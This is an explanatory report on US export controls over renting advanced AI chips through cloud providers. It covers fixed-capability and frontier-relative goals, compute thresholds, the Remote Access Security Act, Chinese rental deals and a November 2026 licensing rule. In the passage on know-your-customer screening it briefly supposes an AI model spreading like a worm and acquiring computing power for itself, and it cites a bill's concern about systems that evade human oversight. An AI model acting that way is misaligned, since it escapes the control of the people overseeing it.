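# Renting AI Chips Through the Cloud: Which Control Goals Can Cloud Rules Serve?

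## What does renting an AI chip mean, and what could a control on it be for?

AI chips are processors designed to do the huge volumes of simple, parallel arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires. They run in data centres, often thousands at a time, and many of the organisations that use them own none. A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud owns and maintains the machines and charges customers for the time they use. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China and certain other countries. Those restrictions applied to hardware that crosses a border and largely did not cover remote access, which means using a chip over a network without possessing it. That changed in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls,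 issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

People who want controls on rented AI chips have two different aims. Some want to keep dangerous abilities, such as expert help with a biological weapon, out of everyone's reach. Others want to keep a rival state's developers behind the leading ones. A rule could serve one of these aims well and the other badly.

Not every AI developer rents chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud providers could help enforce AI regulation, points out that some leading firms run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the largest providers. Most other developers can't afford to build their own data centres. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) estimates that the computation used for training has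 grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, far faster than hardware prices have fallen.

### What the customer gets and what the provider sees

The usual vocabulary for cloud services comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) sorts services by how much of the machine the customer controls. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer obtains processing power, storage and networking and can run "arbitrary software" on them, including its choice of operating system. The provider keeps control of the physical machines and of the layer that assigns them to customers. A customer might order one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, or a cluster of several thousand, then log in and work much as if the machines were on site.

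Customers of hosted model access, unlike those who rent chips, send requests to a model that someone else runs and receive its answers, as ChatGPT users do. In Mell and Grance's scheme this is software as a service, in which the customer uses the provider's application through a browser or a program interface and has no control over the machines it runs on. The customer also never holds the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Platform as a service falls between chip rental and hosted access. Its customers install their own applications on an operating system that the provider manages. Heim and colleagues treat these platforms as equivalent to chip rental if they give customers enough freedom, but exclude ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider.

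For a regulator, the important difference lies in what the company on the other end can observe. Requests to a hosted model pass through the host's own software. The host can read them, refuse some of them and keep a record that ties each one to an account. A company that rents out bare servers has no comparable view. Heim and colleagues used interviews with providers, large and small, together with published privacy policies, to work out what such a company does know:

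| Kind of information | Examples | Does the IaaS provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power consumption, network traffic between servers | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
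| Server measurements | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | Usually not, by design | Already out of the provider's sight |

An IaaS provider therefore has good records of how many chips a customer used and for how long, weaker evidence of who the customer is, and ordinarily no direct knowledge of what the work was for. Modeling proteins for a drug company and modeling them for someone making a poison could produce the same invoice. Newer hardware may let providers see even less. NVIDIA advertises the H100 as the first AI chip with built-in confidential computing, which seals off a customer's entire workload inside the hardware. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more development, the same technology might let customers prove specific facts about their work without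 exposing the code or the data.

A rented chip is in one respect easier to control than a sold one. Egan and Heim observe that once a chip has left the country, the exporting government can neither recall it nor govern its use, and the buyer can pool it with others. A rental gives the customer computing power only while it lasts, and the provider meters it and can end it at any moment. Egan and Heim therefore argue for limiting how much a customer may rent, and against a blanket ban on Chinese customers.

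### Training, fine-tuning, inference and how to count them

Three uses of AI chips matter for policy. In training, a developer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters using a very large body of data. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, usually with a tiny fraction of the original computation. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs. A single answer takes little computation, but the total grows with the number of copies running and their speed, so a large deployment can occupy many chips. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters, and fine-tune it or run it on rented servers without asking the developer.

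The common measure of a training run is its total number of FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, typically a multiplication or an addition. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, this measure appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate the total before a run begins and others can check it afterwards. Its weakness, the paper adds, is that computation is a proxy for a model's capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in their laws on the most capable models, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

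Export controls use another number, which describes the speed of a single chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula for total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, so the 2 in the formula counts it as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

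NVIDIA lists the main version of its H100 chip, for example, at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in its data. BIS counts only performance without the shortcut, which is half as much, or about 989 trillion. Manufacturers' figures already include the factor of 2, so multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the score is the same. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip fell into the most restricted class at a TPP of 4,800, or at a lower score if it had enough performance per square millimetre. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. In its guide to the 2023 rule, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the H100 as an example of a chip for which BIS would probably refuse an export licence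 to China.

TPP doesn't account for how many chips are used or how long they run. That hardly matters for a control on sales, since whoever buys a chip can run it for years. A control on rentals has to account for both, and the provider's invoices are useful for this because chip-hours can be converted into operations. At its peak 16-bit speed, one H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take some 28 million chip-hours, which is equivalent to running 10,000 chips for nearly four months or one eight-chip server for about 400 years. Real runs take longer because no developer keeps its chips at peak speed throughout.

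### Two goals

A fixed-capability goal aims to keep actors from ever reaching a particular dangerous ability, however far the leading developers have advanced. Suppose, as a simplification, that a single number could measure how capable a model is. Let X be the level at which the danger begins, and let A(i, t) be the capability of the best model that actor i can use at time t. The goal holds if A(i, t) < X at all times for every actor that society does not trust with the ability.

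This goal is met only if no outsider ever has X. The list of people to stop is open-ended, because instructions that would let a novice make a pathogen are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Delaying a group from 2028 to 2029 does not meet the goal, because the group still obtains the ability. The extra year has value if somebody uses it to stockpile vaccines or repair vulnerable software, but then the vaccines and repairs provide the protection, and the control only gives people time to prepare them.

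A frontier-relative goal is to keep a particular rival at least a set time behind the world's best AI model. Let F(t) be the capability of the best model at time t, R the rival, and g the lead to be preserved. The goal is met if A(R, t) ≤ F(t − g), meaning that the rival's capability today is no greater than the best model's was a time g ago. Only a few named rivals need to be held back. Delaying a rival by a year is a success, and if g is one year, it meets the goal in full for as long as the gap lasts. A setback that the rival recovers from within a few months does not count.

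A policy can meet one of these goals and fail the other. Suppose the leaders reach X in 2028 and the rival always trails them by exactly one year. A policy that aims at a one-year lead succeeds throughout, but the fixed-capability goal fails in 2029, when the rival reaches X. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes this sequence using hypothetical actors with different budgets. As training becomes cheaper, the largest investor attains a given capability first and one with a moderate budget attains it later. Conversely, if the rival caught up with the leaders but no developer reached X, the policy would meet the fixed-capability goal but not the frontier-relative one.

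Legislators have used both fixed and moving thresholds. An early version of California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. That threshold stays fixed as the technology advances. The European Union's AI Act, as Maldonado notes, defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold moves as they improve. Both texts impose duties on developers and don't deny anyone chips, but rules that do deny chips involve the same choice of threshold.

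The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not separated these goals. In 2023 it justified its chip controls by the need to prevent or limit the development of weapons of mass destruction, but also by America's need to keep its technological leadership and China's ambition to surpass the United States militarily. A government may reasonably want all of this, but even the concern about weapons is about what one state might build. A fixed-capability goal implies stopping many more people when the danger could come from anyone.

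### Three cases

The first case is a small group that wants help with a biological weapon. By the fixed-capability standard, a control fails if the group gets effective help from any model, even one that the leading developers retired long ago. The frontier-relative standard is not relevant here, because nobody is competing with the group and the harm it can do does not depend on how far it is from the frontier. How the group gets access to the model matters a good deal. If it uses a hosted model, the host can see its questions and refuse to answer them. If it downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented server, the cloud provider sees only that a customer is paying for some hours of use.

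Suppose a state's developers are six months behind the leaders. Whether the policy has succeeded depends on the chosen g, since a six-month lead meets a goal of three months but not a goal of a year. Controls that widened the gap from six months to eighteen would be a major success in frontier-relative terms, but the state would still gain every ability the leaders reach, a year later than it otherwise would. Small rentals don't matter in this case. Egan and Heim judged that a handful of restricted chips would give China no advantage over what it already had at home. Renting chips in large volume could narrow the gap, whether the state's developers used them to train new models or to run existing ones on a large scale.

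The remaining case fits neither goal neatly. An unknown developer, perhaps in a friendly country or in the United States itself, starts a training run as large as any in the world. The developer is not on any list of rivals, so a frontier-relative control aimed at China does not cover it. A fixed-capability control should cover it but can't yet be applied, because nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Heim and colleagues expect new capabilities and their risks to emerge first in models that take large amounts of computation to train. Anyone responsible for the safety of frontier AI would want to learn of such a run before it finished. Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer (KYC) screening, under which providers verify who their largest customers are, partly for this purpose. The screening could identify the developers at the cutting edge and warn of sudden advances. They also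 consider the possibility that a customer is an AI model that spreads like a computer worm and tries to acquire computing power for itself.

Safety oversight of frontier developers thus depends on seeing the largest runs, even where no government intends to stop them. A frontier-relative control requires much the same information about a few customers who use enormous numbers of chips. To stop the small group, a provider would have to pick out the smallest job that gives real help with a weapon from all the ordinary jobs of similar size on its servers. The central question about rules for rented chips is whether they can control runs of such different sizes.

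## Why could firms barred from buying AI chips still rent them?

US export law controls the movement of items, and a rented chip stays where it is. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS applies through the Export Administration Regulations, lets the president control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. The law firm Freshfields, in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), explains that a data centre in Southeast Asia or the Middle East could generally sell computing time to a company in China as long as no controlled item went there. Officials and legislators tried several times to narrow this gap, but in the summer of 2026 Chinese companies were still renting chips they could not buy.

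### What counts as an export

Shipping an item out of the United States is an export. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and passing it to a new user within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. Sending software abroad or letting people abroad download it also counts as an export. BIS also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export. In every case, the recipient gets the item or its contents.

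In 2008 an inquirer asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how these rules applied to the new business of selling computing capacity over the internet, and explained that providers could not see which programs their customers ran. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that the service was not subject to the regulations, because the provider ships or transmits nothing to the user. The answer would change if the provider sent controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to the customer. If a foreign customer exported the results of a computation, BIS would not treat the provider as the exporter, since the customer received the main benefit. The provider also did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

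BIS made an exception for certain weapons. Americans need a licence to provide any service that they know will directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or work on missiles in certain countries. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the service will assist such work. Of the older rules on cloud services, this one comes closest to the fixed-capability goal, because the part on chemical and biological weapons applies to every customer in every country. It offers little protection against a small group that rents one server for a few hours, since the provider will rarely have this knowledge.

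The same opinion dealt with an older restriction that did apply to remote use. BIS let exporters ship certain computers without a licence if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them in person or over a network. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to cloud services in which jobs moved among many machines and nobody could tell which machine a given person was using. That reasoning suits a shared pool of servers, but it is much less convincing when a customer reserves thousands of particular chips for years, as many Chinese firms later did.

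The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its position to software five years later, in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). The opinion covers foreign customers who use a program on an American server without downloading it. They send in data and get processed data back, so no software leaves the country. BIS gave the same answer for foreign government customers using certain encryption software. By this reasoning, a customer abroad who sends questions to a hosted AI model does not receive an export of the model.

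Latham & Watkins, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), credits the 2014 opinion with letting online software businesses grow quickly, since they did not have to treat each customer interaction as a possible export. The firm also notes that BIS wrote these opinions to answer particular questions and never intended them as complete rules for the cloud. The opinions were still BIS's position when AI chips became a matter of national security.

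### The chip controls and their two gaps

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, the October 2022 controls covered certain advanced chips, transactions for supercomputers, and dealings with some organisations on the Entity List. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls to make it harder for China to obtain technology for modernising its military. Both rules governed who received the chips. According to Latham & Watkins, customers in China could generally still use the same chips remotely if the hardware was in the United States or in a country where it could be sent without a licence.

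Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, distinguishes two gaps. The first is for data centres in the United States. Selling chips to a company that operates there is not an export, even if the company is a subsidiary of a foreign one, so BIS had few means of controlling who used them. The second is for data centres in third countries. Chips sent there are exports, so BIS could have put conditions about remote users into the export licences, but Tan writes that it had not historically done so.

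Closing only the foreign gap would encourage Chinese firms to rent inside the United States instead. Tan therefore thinks it makes sense to close both gaps at once.

### Four partial measures

The first attempt to make cloud providers identify their customers was based on a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity, rather than on export control law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed rules to carry out that order. According to Blank Rome's *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, the proposal had three parts. American IaaS providers and their foreign resellers would have to run a written programme for verifying customers' identities, much as banks do. The Commerce Department could restrict or forbid access by particular foreign persons or by people in particular places. Providers would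 also have to report any foreign person they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

The proposal would have given the government information it lacked, but only about American providers and the companies that resell their services. It would not have covered a Japanese or Malaysian company renting out its own machines. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the measure as a proposal in March 2025.

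In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to influence where the world's large data centres would be built. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, revised the chip controls worldwide and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each country in the middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country that aligned its own controls with America's could get up to twice as much. Countries could also get around the cap by working with cloud providers that the US government had vetted.

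The caps limited how much hardware a country could hold but did not directly stop a Chinese company from renting some of it. SemiAnalysis judged in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that the rule might meaningfully restrict Chinese access to cloud services, depending on which providers won approval, but that a big loophole remained. The question soon lost its practical importance because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

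Alongside the May announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a policy statement about training AI models for companies headquartered in China and other countries in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* treats the statement as an update of the earlier advisory opinions. A company selling chips to a foreign cloud provider might now need a licence if it knew that the provider would use them to train models for such a customer and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Having reason to know was enough, according to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*.

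Most rentals did not meet both conditions. A seller could know that Alibaba would train a commercial chatbot on rented chips without knowing of any military use. The statement was also about training, so it was less useful against a customer who rented chips to run a finished model. It remained in effect, and after the House voted on a remote access bill in January 2026, Baker McKenzie still cited it as a reason why providing such access could require a licence.

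The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set much more detailed conditions in January 2026, when it loosened the controls on sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as NVIDIA's H200. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences to export these chips to China and Macau, but it now considers applications case by case if the exporter certifies that it meets a series of conditions. For example, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and exports must not delay orders from customers in the United States. The total TPP of a given chip sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total shipped to American customers.

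Several of the certifications concern renting:

- The buyer must have KYC procedures that prevent remote access by military, weapons-related and blacklisted users.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of the intended IaaS customers who are in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba, Macau or Venezuela.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass model weights trained on them to a user whom the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

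BIS explained that the conditions were partly meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, which is close to a frontier-relative goal. The 50 percent limit quantifies this goal, since China's allowance rises with American purchases and has no fixed ceiling.

The conditions apply only to chips exported under these licences, so they had no effect on NVIDIA's newer, faster Blackwell chips in a Malaysian data centre. BIS also kept its presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, could therefore apply to have H200s delivered to China, and BIS would ask who would use them remotely. It could not expect to buy H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent Blackwells from a Malaysian company without any such licence.

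### Why officials might have left the gap open

Tan suggests that the inaction may have been partly deliberate. If Chinese developers rent from American companies, US intelligence agencies may be able to learn what they are doing, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. Renting also brings American companies revenue. The US government can use a possible restriction as a threat only until it imposes the restriction. China could also retaliate against a restriction. When the United States extended its controls in 2025 to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports before the two governments agreed to a one-year truce.

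Another point in Tan's account seems to weaken the intelligence argument. Tan writes that Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries because the United States has less legal and practical ability to collect information there. The customers of most interest to American agencies may therefore already be renting in those countries.

Trump administration officials also disagreed with one another. *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some had long wanted to end offshore renting, while the Commerce Department shelved several draft rules, including one to limit sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

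### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress wanted to give BIS explicit authority over remote access. Senator Dave McCormick said in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), published by his office, that BIS had no authority to require a licence when someone remotely trained a model on American chips. This is compatible with Tan's view that BIS could attach conditions to licences for chips going abroad, because BIS had power over the shipment but did not think it could regulate the rental.

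The House of Representatives passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler introduced a new version, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in the Senate in December 2025. Both bills would amend the 2018 statute, but they define remote access differently.

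| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| What they gain access to | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which sets out the goods, software and technology with specific controls |
| How they gain access | Any network connection, including a cloud service | Infrastructure as a service |
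| When Commerce may act | If it determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy | If it determines that the access is a risk to national security |

Neither bill would itself forbid rentals, because BIS would still have to decide which items and customers to cover and when to grant a licence. The Senate bill gives examples of uses that worry its sponsors, including surveillance that undermines human rights and the training of models that enable weapons of mass destruction, automated cyber attacks or systems that evade human oversight. A fixed-capability goal also covers dangerous abilities like these, but the bill would control access to them only for people connected with a few named countries.

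The main dispute over the wording concerns cloud services. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, argues in its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate definition is too narrow. A company that rented bare servers to train a model would need a licence if BIS required one, but it could train the same model on a managed platform and fall outside the law. IAPS would add platform as a service, including any managed service on which customers can develop, train, fine-tune or run AI models, but would keep the Senate's limit to items on the Commerce Control List.

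The House text seems to cover software as a service, according to both IAPS and Baker McKenzie, so BIS could regulate access to hosted AI models as well as to chips. IAPS cites a recent case in which the Commerce Secretary, relying on rules about military intelligence, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic shut off access to the models, although it was unclear whether those rules covered people who used a model remotely and never received its weights. IAPS sees some merit in covering software as a service if Congress specifies what BIS may and may not do with the power.

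Supporters of the bill regard it as a matter of consistency. In a letter to Senate leaders that members of three other organisations also signed, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argued that the bill creates no new restrictions and only extends an existing authority to remote use. This is true of the text, but Latham & Watkins note that BIS could use the House version to regulate remote access to many technologies other than AI chips. Tan reports opposition from industry groups and from foreign governments that dislike American rules for data centres in their countries.

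As of 30 July 2026, the Senate bill was still waiting for a vote, according to Freshfields. The firm thought the bill had a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence authorisation act. Baker McKenzie had doubted that the Senate would give the bill separate floor time but thought it might pass by unanimous consent. BIS did not need the bill for its November 2026 rule, which requires licences for chip shipments.

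### Who rented, where and how many

Most public information about these rentals comes from journalists. Tan collects several cases. The *Wall Street Journal* investigated the largest, and two technology outlets relayed its findings (Tom's Hardware, *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*; The Decoder, *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*). Some of the rentals were further along than others when the reports appeared.

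| Customer | Provider or location | Chips | Reported purpose | Stage when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | Training AI for finance and science | In use by November 2025 |
| Tencent | Datasection, a Japanese company | 15,000 Blackwells, for $1.2 billion | – | Agreed by December 2025 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | H100s | – | On lease since February 2025 |
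| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 Blackwells, costing some $2.5 billion | Research outside China and service to customers worldwide | Planned |
| ByteDance | Indonesia | More than 7,000 Blackwells | – | Under consideration |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Southeast Asia | – | Training their latest language models | In use |

Aolani had about $100 million of hardware when the *Journal* reported its plans, so the new cluster would make it many times larger. The arrangement reflects export law, since Aolani would own and operate the machines. An NVIDIA spokesman told the *Journal* that the export rules allow such deals by design. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, so it has legitimate commercial reasons to want chips abroad.

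The cases differ greatly in how much they could help a firm in a frontier-relative race. Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. One Blackwell chip does about two and a half times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100. Roughly estimated, INF Tech's chips running at peak speed would take nearly seven months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in several American state laws. Tencent's 15,000 chips would take about a month, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 about two weeks. Real runs would take two or three times as long, but the larger clusters could still finish within a few months.

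Evidence of renting inside the United States is thinner. TweakTown's *Loophole* relays a report by *The Information*, based on two anonymous sources, that ByteDance rented NVIDIA chips from the American company Oracle and that China Telecom had made similar moves with other providers. Americans for Responsible Innovation cite a *Financial Times* report that iFlytek, which the US had sanctioned over human rights violations, also used restricted NVIDIA chips through cloud providers. Tan counts at least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. That count includes entities whether or not they got access, so it is a poor measure of how much computing they obtained.

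### Estimates of the total

Nobody has a reliable total for how much US computing power Chinese firms rent through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud*, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing power of different chips as a number of H100s. The upper figure is a ceiling, which Chinese firms would reach only by renting all the capacity available to them. King started from about 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025, then subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which left 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that American frontier developers use left about 11 million, and further deductions brought the figure to 9 million.

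King based the lower figure on reported deals and thinks it is probably near the truth if the reports are accurate. The deals in the table with a known number of Blackwells add up to far less, about 60,000 chips or some 150,000 H100-equivalents, and most of those chips were planned or under consideration. King's figure must therefore depend heavily on other reports, and on capacity that may not yet have been running. Analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used a simulation to reach a similar estimate of about 1 million.

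King and IAPS calculate that 670,000 H100-equivalents would increase China's computing power by about 60 percent, which implies a base of roughly 1.1 million. That base is uncertain because some of China's chips arrived illegally, and if it is larger, the percentage increase would be smaller.

Smuggling is separate from renting and involves illegally moving restricted chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Indictments and investigative reports accounted for nearly 300,000 of them. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 is close to King's lower figure of 670,000 for renting, but the two figures count different chips. Epoch AI takes its median to be about a third of China's total computing power, which implies a total of around 2 million H100-equivalents. Renting another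 670,000 would add about a third to that total, not 60 percent.

The uncertainty comes from a lack of disclosure, as King knew of no cloud provider that reported its Chinese rentals to the public or to the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* therefore argues for know-your-customer (KYC) screening, because the US government needs the information even if it decides not to stop anyone from renting.

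### Kimi K3 and the review of August 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. Stanciuc reports that its benchmark scores came close to those of the newest American models. Soon afterwards a senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining NVIDIA's best hardware illegally and of using the same kind of chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Only the first would clearly have broken the export rules of the time.

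A few days later, BIS's enforcement arm began a review, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Stanciuc. Officials were drawing up a list of countries with black markets that send restricted chips into China, which is ordinary enforcement work. They were also drawing up a second list, of countries where Chinese firms used the chips remotely, even though that was legal.

Other deals had already shown that Chinese firms could get access to Blackwell chips by entirely legal means, and had shown it more clearly than Kimi K3, from which Stanciuc draws that conclusion. The accusation against Moonshot does not establish which chips trained Kimi K3, or how much of the work Moonshot did on rented hardware. But Kimi K3 made offshore renting an urgent issue for officials who had tolerated it. Three months after the review began, BIS issued its rule on remote access.

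## What does the US rule of November 2026 restrict?

The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones. Exporters already needed a licence to ship such chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS told exporters to keep applying for these licences (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The new rule applies the same headquarters test to customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

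### How the control works

The new control, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, applies to the chips. BIS has not declared that renting out computing power is an export. Anyone who exports or reexports the chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if the chips are for a data centre that will serve certain customers on a large scale. Lawyers call this an end-use control because the need for a licence depends on the item's intended use.

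According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, which BIS lists separately. Export law usually exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content, but that exemption does not apply here. A server built in Taiwan around covered American chips therefore needs a licence even if none of its other parts are American.

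The rule applies only if the exporter has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go to such a data centre. As in BIS's older weapons rules, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen, so a seller can't escape the rule by ignoring obvious signs. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. This is a large change from its 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS told cloud providers they did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

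Under the customer test, the control applies if a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or any country in Country Group D:5. ByteDance's Singapore office therefore counts as a Chinese customer. The data centre's location does not affect this test, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restricted data centres as being in the embargoed countries. The control also covers indirect access and computing power supplied "to or for" such a company, so it would still apply if a Malaysian reseller rented chips and passed them on to a Chinese firm.

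The rule applies only if the computing power exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP scores of all the chips that count. Operators can't stay below the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips between neighbouring buildings, because the rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster explains that these are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

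The rule is less clear about how to count several customers in one place. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers once to access for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". Suppose two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 500 H100s in the same data centre. Each has about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they exceed it. A cautious operator would count their chips together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the aggregation method among the main issues that companies should consider raising in comments to BIS.

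An operator may also need a licence to change customers after its chips arrive. If a Japanese operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve a Japanese bank and leases half of them to Tencent a year later, no chip moves and no new sale takes place. But export law treats a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence before it makes the switch, even if it took no part in the original export. Without this provision, an operator could buy chips for an acceptable customer and replace that customer a month later.

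Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a company that needs to keep buying chips. BIS does not call the continued service a violation, perhaps because an arrangement that began before the rule may involve no new export or transfer for which it could require a licence. The rule also includes a 30-day allowance for some shipments that were already on their way.

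BIS will review applications case by case. It has not announced a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement is not a ban. BIS could treat a Chinese insurer that wants 1,000 H100s to process claims differently from an AI laboratory that wants 30,000. How strict the rule is in practice will depend heavily on these decisions.

Providers don't need a licence under this control for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows each user. BIS mentions online retailers and social media companies as users of such systems and considers the work less of a threat to national security. Alibaba, an online retailer, and ByteDance, which runs TikTok, were both reportedly training their latest language models on rented chips in Southeast Asia. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which an IaaS provider ordinarily cannot see. A customer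 could use the same cluster to recommend videos by day and train a language model at night, and the provider would need some way to tell the difference.

### The five added countries

A separate part of the rule restricts exports by destination, whoever the customer is. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, subject to monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

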